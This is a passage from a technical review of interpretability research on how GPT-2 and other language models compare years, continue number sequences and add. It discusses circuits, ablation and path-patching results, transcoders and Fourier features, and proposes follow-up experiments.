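Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by letting the original prompt reach the logits only along the circuit's paths and feeding the 1701 prompt to everything else. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, so the circuit kept about 89% of it, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. Extending the circuit back to the input tokens gave a probability difference of 71.5%.

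This test is demanding because most of the model is computing on a year that pushes the answer in the wrong direction. It therefore measures more than the effect of missing information, and some of the nine points lost may come from the outside components pushing the answer toward years after 01.

The opposite test gave the circuit the 1701 prompt and the rest of the model the original prompt. The score fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over 00 to 99 would average about −2%, so the altered model did worse than one with no information about the start year. It favoured wrong years, as expected if the circuit was now picking years after 01. This is good evidence that the circuit controls the answer, but it does not measure how the model would behave without the circuit, because the 1701 prompt supplied information about another year.

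Later work with a different method supports the idea that few heads are involved. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) splits each head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, and calculates how much of the deviation reaches the answer. On the year task, the method selected about eight of the 144 heads (5.5%). This set reproduced the full model's behaviour better than at least 80% of random sets, even when the random sets contained up to about 60% of the heads. The comparison used only ten random draws. The circuits found by hand did better than automatically found ones of the same size.

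GPT-2 small favours later numbers whatever the noun, and it does so even without the word "lasted", as in "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and "The price of that necklace ranges from $17YY to $17". With everything outside the original circuit ablated, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on the first prompt and 88.9% on the second. It kept only 67.8% on rising sequences such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", until Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 to the circuit, which raised the figure to 90.3%.

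### What the MLPs compute

The attention heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which upweight later years. The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 upweight the years above YY. MLP 11 upweights roughly the first 50 years after YY, which limits the predicted length of the event. MLP 8's output looks like a marker for particular years, with no such cutoff.

Hanna and colleagues explained MLP 8's role using path patching. They measured how much performance fell when they replaced either an MLP's direct contribution to the logits or its contribution through the later MLPs in the circuit.

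| MLP | Fall through the direct route | Fall through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 affects the answer mostly through the MLPs after it, so direct logit attribution alone would understate its importance. MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly, and MLP 11 has no later MLP to act through.

Hanna and colleagues then examined the neurons in MLP 10, because it has the largest direct effect of the three MLPs. They replaced the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons, one at a time. Most replacements made almost no difference, and even the most important neurons did not individually compute "later than".

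The reason lies in how a neuron contributes to the logits. Neuron $i$ adds

$$c_i(y, YY) = a_i(YY)\,(w_i \cdot u_y)$$

to the logit of year $y$, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and $u_y$ is that year's row of the output matrix. Only the activation depends on the start year. A different start year makes the neuron's pattern over the output years stronger or weaker but doesn't change its shape. A greater-than operation needs a pattern whose boundary moves, from 32 to 33 when the start year is 32 and from 75 to 76 when it is 75.

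Several fixed patterns can produce a moving boundary if different start years activate different combinations of them. In this made-up example, the only possible answers are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Neuron A is always active and adds (−1, 1, 1, 1) to their logits. Neuron B is active only for start years above 20 and adds (0, −2, 0, 0). Neuron C is active only above 30 and adds (0, 0, −2, 0).

| Start year | Active neurons | Logit of 10 | Logit of 20 | Logit of 30 | Logit of 40 |
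|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | A, B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | A, B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The sum favours exactly the later years in every row, though no single neuron does. The real neurons are less tidy, but some have similar roles. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 favours later years whatever the start year. The tenth lowers the logits of all years, but only for start years in roughly the last decade of the century. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the others.

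The ten most important neurons together favour later years, but imperfectly. The summed effect of the top 100 or 200 rises consistently from YY to YY + 1. Hanna and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other MLPs.

Ablating one neuron leaves most of the pattern in place, so a single neuron is too small a unit to explain the answer. The whole of MLP 10 may be too large, since it includes thousands of neurons that have little to do with this task but may matter for others.

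### The number structure that ablation could not confirm

The vectors that enter these MLPs are ordered by start year. Hanna and colleagues plotted the inputs to MLP 8 in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the years ran clockwise in order. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, had the same order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, did not. The token embeddings already largely have this order, although the years 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there.

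The MLPs may not use this order to tell which years are later. When Hanna and colleagues ablated the dimensions from the plot, performance changed little. They also erased the start year from the heads' outputs using LEACE, a method that removes everything about a chosen quantity that a linear calculation could recover. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

Hanna and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about a fifth of the score and nearly twice the loss when the circuit was tested alone, so the linear information probably contributes something. Most of the ability remains without it. MLPs are nonlinear and could use traces of the start year that LEACE leaves behind, or the year could reach them through heads outside the circuit.

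Finding that GPT-2 represents numbers in order is therefore weak evidence about what caused an answer, right or wrong. A researcher who found the years out of order on failed prompts would still have to show that restoring the order changed the output.

For the same reason, it is unclear what to call the mechanism. The heads might pass a year to MLPs that have memorised which years come after it, which would make the circuit a lookup table. Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2's ability between memorisation and general arithmetic, because the model recognises suitable contexts and finds the relevant number but cannot do closely related tasks such as picking a smaller number.

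### Replacing the MLPs with simpler features

Because the computation involves many neurons, two later studies replaced GPT-2's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP. Only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, are active at a time. If it imitates the MLP well, we may be able to describe what hundreds of neurons do with a few features.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a transcoder for MLP 10 and tested it on the 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The features that varied most across these prompts were active for particular ranges of start years and favoured the years that followed. Their strongest inputs came from two-digit numbers through attention head 9.1. Hanna and colleagues had traced that head's effect mainly to MLP 9, so the transcoder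 adds detail on how the head affects MLP 10.

Dunefsky and colleagues then zeroed all but the *k* most variable features or neurons and measured the probability difference. The features did better than the neurons when fewer than 24 were kept. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and leaving it out avoided the drop. They observed that this feature raises the logits of all the years about equally and suggested that this might explain the drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because raising all the years' logits by the same amount leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged.

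The feature that harms performance belongs to the transcoder, which did not recover the full performance of the original MLP. The fault could therefore be in the transcoder, and only an intervention in GPT-2's own MLP 10 could show that the model has it too.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders trained on 100 million tokens. Their features can contribute to the imitated outputs of the MLP in their own layer and of MLPs in later layers. The transcoders have 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, with about 79 active at a time. Their token accuracy was 59%, so they are a rough substitute for the model.

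Goodfire used the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to select the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten highest logits. It then measured how these features affected every output year for every start year.

The method recovered the broad outline of the mechanism. Many connections ran from the start year to the last position, and the most influential features favoured larger numbers. In ordinary text, one of these features, in layer 8, was active before the later years in a passage full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another was also active before large prices, percentages and measurements.

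The method did not recover a clear boundary that moves with the start year. The layer 8 feature favoured years above about 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would support 62 even when the start year was 1790. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only for start years from 6 to 14 and favoured years from about 10 to 30, while another contributed only for start year 11. Goodfire suggests that many similar features may cover the remaining start years. A collection of narrow features would look more like a lookup table than the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described.

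The layer 8 feature also seems to conflict with the finding that MLP 8 has no clear preference for later years. This may be because Goodfire added up each feature's contributions to its own layer and all later ones, so a layer 8 feature in the transcoder can include computation that GPT-2 does in MLPs 9 to 11.

Some features had no obvious connection to the task. One favoured even years after odd start years and was also active between opposites, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Another favoured multiples of five. A third was active only for start years below 27 and favoured small numbers, which Goodfire describes as seemingly incorrect for this task. After 1711, however, fairly small numbers such as 15 and 20 are correct. The feature may partly reflect GPT-2's tendency to predict events of realistic length, and its presence does not show that it causes errors.

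Goodfire acknowledges that choosing features from several prompts might have removed irrelevant ones and produced a cleaner circuit. The comparison also covered only features at the last position. A later year was the right answer to every prompt, so the replication doesn't show which features are active when GPT-2 wrongly picks a later year.

### Later years where earlier ones are right

Hanna and colleagues examined cases where GPT-2 small wrongly picks a later year, such as after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17". The model also picks a larger number after "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where they expected a smaller one because years BC count down. The BC prompt is less clear-cut, since a war that began in 750 BC could in principle end in a year AD, and then a larger number might be right.

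Hanna and colleagues used path patching on both prompts and found nearly the same components as on the original task. When they ablated everything outside the original circuit, the model kept over 90% of its tendency to favour later years, so that circuit is nearly enough on its own to produce these errors.

The circuit also seems to act by default. GPT-2 small mostly continues short, random sequences of years from one century with a later year, even though the next could be earlier or later. Earlier years become more common as the sequence gets longer, reaching 50% when it contains 20 entries. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit produces this behaviour. The model may therefore choose a later year in the "ended … started" prompt because nothing in the prompt overrides this default, rather than because it misreads the order of events.

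Other errors, such as repeating YY after "17YY is smaller than 17", have a different source. On the falling sequence "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", where a smaller number should follow, the model spreads its probability about evenly on both sides of YY. Hanna and colleagues attribute both errors to components outside the circuit, but they publish detailed path-patching results only for the prompts on which the circuit is active. The circuit is therefore clearly not responsible for the repeated year, but it is unclear which components are.

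Path patching on the failing prompt suggests that the repeated year comes from somewhere other than the circuit's heads. The logit lens could wrongly implicate those heads because they favour YY directly.

### What the path-patching evidence leaves open

Path patching shows that the circuit is necessary for right answers on the original task and that it produces most of the wrong preference on the "ended … started" task. It is still unknown whether changing the circuit would correct the error. People doing this kind of research tend to confuse these three questions.

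When Hanna and colleagues path-patched the circuit's components on the failing prompts, performance improved, because the components had been favouring the wrong years. But it improved without any part of the model having worked out which years come before the one in the prompt. The replacement input came from a prompt with the year 01. If the prompt says the war ended in 1760, a component that receives the 1701 version will favour every year after 1701. Most of those years are before 1760, so they count as right.

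Swapping only the year also limits what path patching can find. "Ended in the year 1760" and "ended in the year 1701" contain the same verb, so a component that responds only to the verb has the same output in both runs. Swapping those outputs changes nothing, so the component appears irrelevant. The experiments can trace how information about the year moves through the model, but they can't locate the part that should have made it pick an earlier year.

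To look for that part, a researcher could swap the verbs and keep the year, so that "The war started in the year 1760 and ended in the year 17" becomes "The war ended in the year 1760 and started in the year 17". The two prompts have the same number of tokens, and a component whose output changes between them responds to the order of the verbs. Since GPT-2 favours later years after both prompts, the component's effect on the answer may be slight, so the researcher would need a continuous score. Hanna and colleagues do not establish why the circuit activates on the wrong prompts or whether this could be prevented.

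### The missing ablation experiment

Testing whether the circuit's removal restores an earlier year would take six steps:

1. Write prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", with many nouns and with YY between 20 and 80. For each, write a matching prompt with "started" and "ended" exchanged, which GPT-2 should answer correctly.
2. Run the unmodified model. Record separately the total probability of years before YY, of years after it, of YY itself and of all other tokens.
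3. Average the output of each circuit component at the last position over prompts with every value of YY, so that the average contains no information about a particular year.
4. Replace the outputs of the four MLPs and the circuit's heads with these averages, and record the same probabilities again.
5. Repeat the ablation on the matching prompts. Also ablate the same number of heads from the same layers and four other MLPs, to see how much change comes from general damage.
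6. Repeat the test with smaller parts of the circuit, such as the heads alone, MLP 10 alone, or the ten neurons in MLP 10 with the largest effects.

The probability difference, with its sign reversed so that earlier years count as right, would be misleading by itself, because the model can score well without comparing any year with YY. Suppose the ablation leaves the model spreading its probability evenly over 00 to 99. When YY is 80, 80% of the probability is on earlier years, and the model scores 60%. When YY is 20, it scores −60%.

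The reversed cutoff sharpness, $p_{YY-1} - p_{YY+1}$, helps avoid this problem. If the output no longer depends on YY, neighbouring years should usually have similar probabilities, and the differences should roughly cancel over many values of YY. A consistently positive value means the probability falls as the candidate year passes YY, as it must for the model to choose an earlier year.

| Result of the ablation | Most likely explanation |
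|---|---|
| Earlier years lead, with a sharp cutoff at YY | Another mechanism picks earlier years, and the circuit had been overriding it |
| The probability no longer depends on YY | The circuit produced the error, but nothing else supplies the right answer |
| Later years still lead, with a sharp cutoff at YY | Other components also favour later years, or make up for the loss |
| The model repeats YY | A copying mechanism outside the circuit takes over |

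A mechanism for earlier years might itself use MLPs 8 to 11, so ablating them entirely could remove it along with the source of the error. Step 6 is meant to address this weakness in the experiment. If removing only the ten neurons produced earlier years but removing the whole MLP did not, the loss of that mechanism would be the likely reason.

On existing evidence, the ablation would probably stop GPT-2 from wrongly favoring later years but would not make it favor earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues found no prompt on which GPT-2 small clearly picks an earlier year. Even on the falling sequence, where other components determine the output, the probability spreads to both sides of YY. The wrong answer would then have two causes: the circuit is active in the wrong context, and the model has no other mechanism that could replace it.

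The reverse experiment would help explain the error on "17YY is smaller than 17", where the useful circuit is inactive. A researcher could take the outputs of MLPs 8 to 11 at the last position of "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17" and insert them at the last position of the failing prompt, with the same YY in both. If GPT-2 then picked a later year, the error would come from the prompt's failure to activate the circuit. If it still repeated YY, the components that copy the year would be overriding the circuit even when it is active, and the next step would be to ablate those components.

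## Which components continue a sequence of numbers

Unlike a year prompt, which has dozens of right answers, "1 2 3 4" has only one obvious continuation, so researchers can study one specific mistake, repeating the 4 instead of continuing to 5. Lan and Barez (2023), in *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, searched GPT-2 small for the components that make it continue the sequence. Lan et al. (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, extended the work to other mathematical prompts.

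### The prompts and the score

The sequences use numerals, number words or months. Some prompts contain only the sequence, while others spread it over short sentences, as in "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3." The number words stop at twenty because GPT-2 small could not continue past it, even when the prompt supplied the first half of "twenty-one". Lan and Barez also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their results therefore show which components the model needs to answer correctly, but provide little evidence about what causes the errors GPT-2 makes on its own.

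They score the model by comparing the logit of the next member of the sequence with the logit of the last one in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(L_{\text{next}} - L_{\text{last}})_{\text{ablated}}}{(L_{\text{next}} - L_{\text{last}})_{\text{full model}}}$$

The difference is the correct number's logit minus the repeated number's logit, which is the error margin with its sign reversed. Suppose the full model gives the correct number, "5", a logit of 14 and the repeated number, "4", a logit of 10. If an ablation changes these to 12 and 11, the difference falls from 4 to 1 and the score is 25%. A negative score means that the ablated model gives the repeated number the higher logit.

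Repeating a number is a natural error for GPT-2. Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, a student project at the University of Chicago, explains that these models use the same matrix to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn the final vector into logits. If the embedding of 4 passed through the model unchanged, the model would usually predict 4 again, so the heads and MLPs have to change the vector to produce 5.

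But the score misses other mistakes. If an ablation made "6" the top token, the score could stay high as long as "5" remained well above "4". Lan and Barez chose the last member because it often ranks second, yet in both numeral examples they print layer by layer, the second-ranked token at the end is the number after next. For example, after "8 9 10 11", the model's top two tokens are 12 and 13. A study of skipped numbers would need a different comparison. Months caused another problem. Scores against the last month sometimes exceeded 150%, and the first version of the paper used the first month in the prompt instead.

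### Pruning the model to a circuit

Lan and Barez found their circuits by removing heads until the model could barely do the task:

1. Run the model on corrupted sequences, in which random members of the same kind replace the real ones and the last two are never in order. Average each head's output over these runs.
2. Starting in the last layer, replace one head's output with its average and compute the score.
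3. If the score stays above 80%, leave the head ablated. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue to layer 0. This completes the backward sweep.
5. Do the same from the first layer to the last, which is the forward sweep, and keep alternating until a sweep removes nothing.

They then used path patching on the remaining components to find which connections the circuit needs, with the same 80% threshold. (One appendix describes the replacement values as resampled and not averaged, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

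The result depends on the order in which the search removes heads. If two heads can each do the same job, a backward sweep removes the later one and then has to keep the earlier one, while a search that started with a forward sweep would remove the earlier one and keep the later. Lan and Barez found several slightly different circuits with similar scores, although the most important heads appeared in most of them. Removing heads in the last few layers often raised the score, which also lets the search discard a useful head elsewhere without the score falling below the threshold.

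They tested each finished circuit on all three tasks, along with the circuit for predicting names.

| Circuit | Score on numerals | Score on number words | Score on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.0% | 48.4% | 113.5% |
| Number words | 87.4% | 81.1% | 103.6% |
| Months | 43.7% | 32.4% | 80.3% |
| Name prediction | −6.7% | −15.8% | −9.2% |

The scores on the diagonal are close to 80% because the search stops there, so they are not independent evidence that the circuits are right. The off-diagonal scores are more informative. The name-prediction circuit fails everywhere, so moderate size alone is not enough for a circuit to succeed. The numerals circuit does better on months than the full model, but gets only about half the full score on number words. All but one of its heads also belong to the number-words circuit, so writing the answer as a word seems to take extra components.

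### What the heads appear to do

Five heads stand out. Lan and Barez inferred each head's role mostly from where it attends. They measured its importance by ablating it twice, once in the pruned circuit and once in the otherwise intact model. The table gives both performance drops as percentages, with the circuit first.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
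| 0.1 | Recognises repeated tokens of any kind | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
| 1.5 | Links a sequence member to earlier ones of the same type | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | not in circuit / 13 |
| 4.4 | Links members that follow one another in order | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | Passes information about the sequence to the last position | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | Favours the next member | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

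Head 0.1 probably detects duplicate tokens rather than numbers. Wang and colleagues had already identified it as a duplicate-token head, and prompts with sentences like "Chelsea born in 3" repeat many tokens. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 are more selective. When a prompt mixes numbers with names, numbers in these heads attend to earlier numbers, but names do not attend to earlier names. Head 7.11 appears to receive their output and attends from the last position to the sequence members. Head 9.1 attends mostly to the most recent member.

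An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not how later layers use that information. The first four roles are therefore less certain than the last, which is also supported by evidence about the head's output.

### One head, two verdicts

Of the five heads, head 0.1 is the most important for numerals when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and the least important when the model is intact. Ablating it causes a drop of 44% in the first case and 5% in the second. Someone looking for the cause of a numeral error by ablating one head at a time in the intact model would probably overlook it.

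Lan and Barez offer two explanations. The intact model may have backup components that take over when head 0.1 is missing, which pruning had already removed from the circuit. Alternatively, head 0.1 may itself be a backup that matters only once other parts are gone. The two numbers alone do not show which explanation is right. The same is true for heads 1.5, 4.4 and 9.1, whose drops on numerals are also much smaller in the intact model. Head 7.11 has similar drops in both, 42% in the circuit and 47% in the intact model, so it is the best supported of the five for numerals.

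Number words show the reverse pattern. All five heads matter more in the intact model, where ablating head 0.1 lowers the score by 92%, compared with 79% in the circuit. Backups cannot explain this. One possibility is that ablating a head disrupts components outside the circuit, which pruning had already removed. The scale may also explain part of the difference. If both drops are percentages of the full model's score, the circuit starts at only 81%, so it has less room to fall, and a drop of 79 points leaves it near zero.

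A claim that head 0.1 matters for counting has to specify the kind of sequence and the state of the rest of the model. A head's absence from a circuit is also weak evidence that the head is irrelevant. The months circuit does not contain head 1.5, but removing that head from the intact model still lowers the score on months by 13%.

The choice of corrupted sequences also affects which components appear important, as Teplica found on DistilGPT2. The model almost always continues sequences of consecutive numbers correctly. Teplica used resample ablation, which replaces a component's output on one sequence, such as "147 148 149 150", with its output on another, such as "325 326 327 328". With all the MLPs and only six heads left intact, the model still predicted the next number with 86% accuracy. Head 2.4 had almost no effect in this test, but it appeared very important when the replacement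 outputs came from random numbers.

This is probably because another consecutive sequence still shows that the numbers are counting up, and changes only the current position in the count. Random numbers remove both kinds of information. Head 2.4 attends to the number one below the current one, which would help the model detect a counting sequence. Lan and Barez used random members, so their method should find heads that help detect counting, and heads 1.5 and 4.4 may be examples. Replacing the outputs of these two heads with those from another ordered sequence would test this. If the drops disappeared, the two heads would be helping GPT-2 detect that it should count, and some other component would be supplying the number.

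### Whether head 9.1 or MLP 9 does the counting

Some component has to turn 4 into 5, and there are two candidates in layer 9.

The case for head 9.1 starts from what it would output if it attended to a single token. *Successor Heads* (2023), a follow-up to the next-day study by Gould and colleagues, defines a test for this. It takes a token's embedding, passes it through MLP 0, and then applies the head's own matrices and the output matrix:

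$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $W_E$ gives the embedding of token $t$, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $t$ is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. The successor score is the share of tokens from days, months, number words and similar lists on which the head passes. In GPT-2 small, the output of MLP 0 alone does not give the successor, so MLP 0 is not the component that increments the token in this test.

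Lan and Barez used a slightly different test, which counts a success if the next number is among the head's top five tokens. Head 9.1 scored 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% on number words, while the average head scored about 3% on both. For "78", its top three tokens were 79, 80 and 81. In 59% of cases, the original number was also among the head's top five. The head promotes several larger numbers at once, so it counts more loosely than the name "successor head" suggests. *Successor Heads* also reports a bias toward larger numbers in heads of this type. This may be useful for predicting years, where any later year will do.

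Given "August", the head's top tokens are "eighth", a fragment of that word, and "ninth", none of which is a month. Ablating the head still lowers performance on months by 44%, so it must contribute something that later components convert into the name of a month or use in another way.

The evidence that MLP 9 helps continue a sequence comes from ablation and the logit lens. Lan and Barez report in their main text that removing MLP 9 lowers performance by more than 90%, but the table in their appendix gives smaller drops of 71% on numerals and 84% on both number words and months. Only removing MLP 0 has a comparable effect, with drops of 63%, 96% and 85%, probably because so much of the model uses its output as an extended embedding. Removing any other MLP lowers performance on numerals by at most 33%.

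The logit lens shows the answer changing at the same point. The top token is usually the last member of the sequence after layer 8 and the next member after layer 9. This happened on 99.7% of the 1,536 prompts with numerals separated by other words, 90.9% of those with number words and 97.3% of those with months. Many of the exceptions among number words differ only in format. When the answer is "ten", layer 9 often produces the numeral "10" and a later layer changes it to the word. GPT-2 seems able to determine the right number before its format, and an error in the second step would produce a wrong token for a reason unrelated to counting.

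Lan and Barez conclude that MLP 9 is largely responsible for finding the next member and that head 9.1 may only boost the answer or act as a backup. This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. First, their layer-by-layer results show the top tokens after each MLP, and the heads in layer 9 run before its MLP, so a change between MLP 8 and MLP 9 could come from head 9.1, MLP 9 or both. Second, the score rises equally whether a component adds 2 to the logit of "5" or subtracts 2 from the logit of "4", so an MLP that only suppressed the last number would look as important as one that computed the next.

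There is some evidence that MLP 9 works by suppression. Gould and colleagues applied the logit lens immediately before and after each MLP on their weekday prompts, which separates the MLP's effect from that of the attention heads in its layer. MLP 9 increased the probability of the correct day more than any other MLP, by shifting probability from the day in the prompt to the next day. The researchers call it a "decopying" MLP, which offsets the heads that copy the day in the prompt.

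They then built a much smaller model from GPT-2's MLP 0, head 9.1 and head 10.3, which copies the day from the prompt. They made both heads attend only to the day. This model failed on two of the seven days, in one case because the current day's logit was too high. Adding MLP 9 corrected both. The same parts also got eleven of the twelve months right, giving "Aug" instead of "August" for the other.

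Most plausibly, head 9.1 raises the logit of the next item in the sequence, and MLP 9, which takes the head's output as one of its inputs, lowers the logits of earlier items. This fits the weekday results well but the numeral results less well. Removing head 9.1 from the intact model causes a drop of only 9% on numerals, so another component, possibly MLP 9, must also be able to supply the next number. A researcher could test this by ablating head 9.1 on numeral prompts and recording the logits of the last and next numbers separately, just before and just after MLP 9. If the last number were "4" and the logit of "5" still rose sharply, MLP 9 would be helping to supply the next number. If only the logit of "4" fell, the next number would have to come from elsewhere.

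### From counting to arithmetic

Lan and Barez also asked whether the components for counting take part in sums. GPT-2 small gets too few sums right to test this, so they used Llama-2-7B. The same pruning method, with a single backward sweep, found circuits of roughly 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads. Two of the most important heads resemble heads in GPT-2 small. Like head 4.4, head 5.25 responds to members in sequence. Like head 9.1, head 20.17 favours the next member, though its successor score is only 33%.

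The researchers zero-ablated each circuit's heads and counted how many of 50 prompts of each type the model then got wrong. For comparison, they did the same with 50 random sets of 100 heads and averaged the error counts.

| Task | Numeral heads ablated | Number-word heads ablated | Month heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Counting in threes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
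| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |

Lan and Barez take this as a sign that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits. The random sets were larger than the selected ones, so the number of heads does not explain the contrast. However, the random sets were not matched by layer, and zero-ablating 80 heads adds a great deal of distortion. All the test prompts involved numbers, months or dates, so the selected heads might also be necessary for almost any other text. Huang found this to be partly true of the copying heads in GPT-2. One-digit sums also stayed correct more often than two-digit ones, possibly because Llama-2 writes each digit as a separate token, so longer answers have more places to go wrong.

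A smaller test ablated only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. This made the model get 37% of 43 questions wrong, such as which month comes nine months after August, compared with 13% for random sets of three heads. On questions that add days to a date, the figures were 24% and 9%. The mistakes were often small. Asked for the date 26 days after August 19th, the ablated model answered September 12th instead of September 14th. By contrast, the model failed on most simple sequences, such as "1 2 3", only after losing about 40 to 80 heads. Lan and Barez suggest that the model is less certain of its answers to the word problems, so small damage can change them. The larger effect of these three heads on harder questions is therefore weak evidence that they do the arithmetic.

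### A counting error that GPT-2 makes by itself

All the errors above came from ablation. Gould and colleagues, whose next-day study is a blog post, also tested a counting prompt that GPT-2 small fails even without ablation. The prompt contains one number, and the correct answer is the next number. The model did badly even on numbers from 1 to 10, and the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell toward zero for larger numbers.

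A stripped-down model in which head 9.1 attended only to the number got 83 of the first 100 numbers right, and it assigned the right answer an average probability of 74%. It did not need head 10.3 or MLP 9 to refine the output. GPT-2 therefore contains a part that can answer most of these prompts correctly, although the complete model does not give those answers.

This differs from the failure on earlier years, where no component seemed able to supply the right answer. But the experiment both removed most of the model and redirected head 9.1's attention, so the intact model may fail because the head attends too little to the number or because other components outweigh what it adds. Redirecting the head's attention while leaving the rest of the model intact would distinguish these explanations. That change made right answers more likely on the weekday prompts, but for numbers Gould and colleagues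 report only the combined intervention.

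## How attention and MLP layers produce different addition errors

Because GPT-2 small fails at sums, researchers have studied addition in larger models or trained a GPT-2 model on sums first. Most treat the heads in a layer as one unit, the attention layer, and compare it with the MLP. In a version of GPT-2 trained on sums, damaging the attention layers produces visibly different wrong answers from damaging the MLPs. A wrong answer is not enough to identify the damaged part, however, because several other faults could produce the same wrong numbers.

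### Carrying the numbers and computing the sum

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied GPT-J 6B, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They used resample ablation, replacing the activation of one attention layer or MLP at one token position with its activation on another question, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards that question's answer. In GPT-J, attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects at the last token position.

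A layer's output could matter because it carries the numbers in the question or because it carries the result. To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues swapped layer outputs between questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an output carries only the result, swapping it should change very little. When the results differed, the MLPs in the second half of GPT-J, acting at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the combined effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale). When the results were equal, their share fell to 4.4%, while the largest attention-layer effects stayed about the same.

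Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention carries the numbers to the last position and the late MLPs turn them into the result. They did not analyze the heads within a layer separately, and their account does not predict what kind of wrong number a failure in each part would cause.

### Writing an answer as a sum of waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, link attention and MLP layers to two different kinds of error. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 (48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters), on 27,400 sums worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." No number in a question exceeded 260, so no answer exceeded 520 and every number was a single token. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of 3,420 held-out sums right, which leaves about nine errors.

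The logit lens showed the answer emerging gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Zhou and colleagues then applied the lens to each layer's output separately. On 15 + 93, many MLPs raised the logits of the numbers around 108. Other outputs raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals, such as even numbers for MLP 33 and, for attention layer 40, numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

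Waves are a convenient way to describe both patterns. Any list of logits for the numbers 0 to 520 can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the calculation that finds these waves is called a Fourier transform. A wave that peaks at 108 gives the number *n* a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (n - 108)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the period, the distance from one peak to the next. The *k*th wave has a period of 520/*k*.

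The slowest wave has a period of 520 and a single broad peak. It gives 108 a score of 1 and 107 a score of 0.9999, so it indicates the rough size of the answer but barely distinguishes neighbouring numbers. A wave with a period of 2 gives every even number a score of 1 and every odd number a score of −1. It easily distinguishes 107 from 108, but it can't distinguish 108 from 8 or 508. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at the numbers that end in 8.

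Zhou and colleagues classify the 50th wave and those after it as fast, which means they have periods of 10.4 or less. In the last 15 layers, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a wave with a period of 2.5 repeats every five steps, so it also carries the remainder after division by 5. Fast waves were strong in both attention and MLP layers, but only the MLP layers had strong slow waves.

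The slow waves can be imprecise. If they narrow the answer to a few numbers around 108, and the fast waves indicate that it is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, only 108 fits. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues kept a single wave in every layer's output. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the model missed the exact answer about 96.5% of the time, but its answers clustered around the right one.

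### Filtering out one kind of wave

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues used a filter to remove either the slow or the fast ones from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers or both. They did not ablate whole layers because that would have removed everything else in those outputs too.

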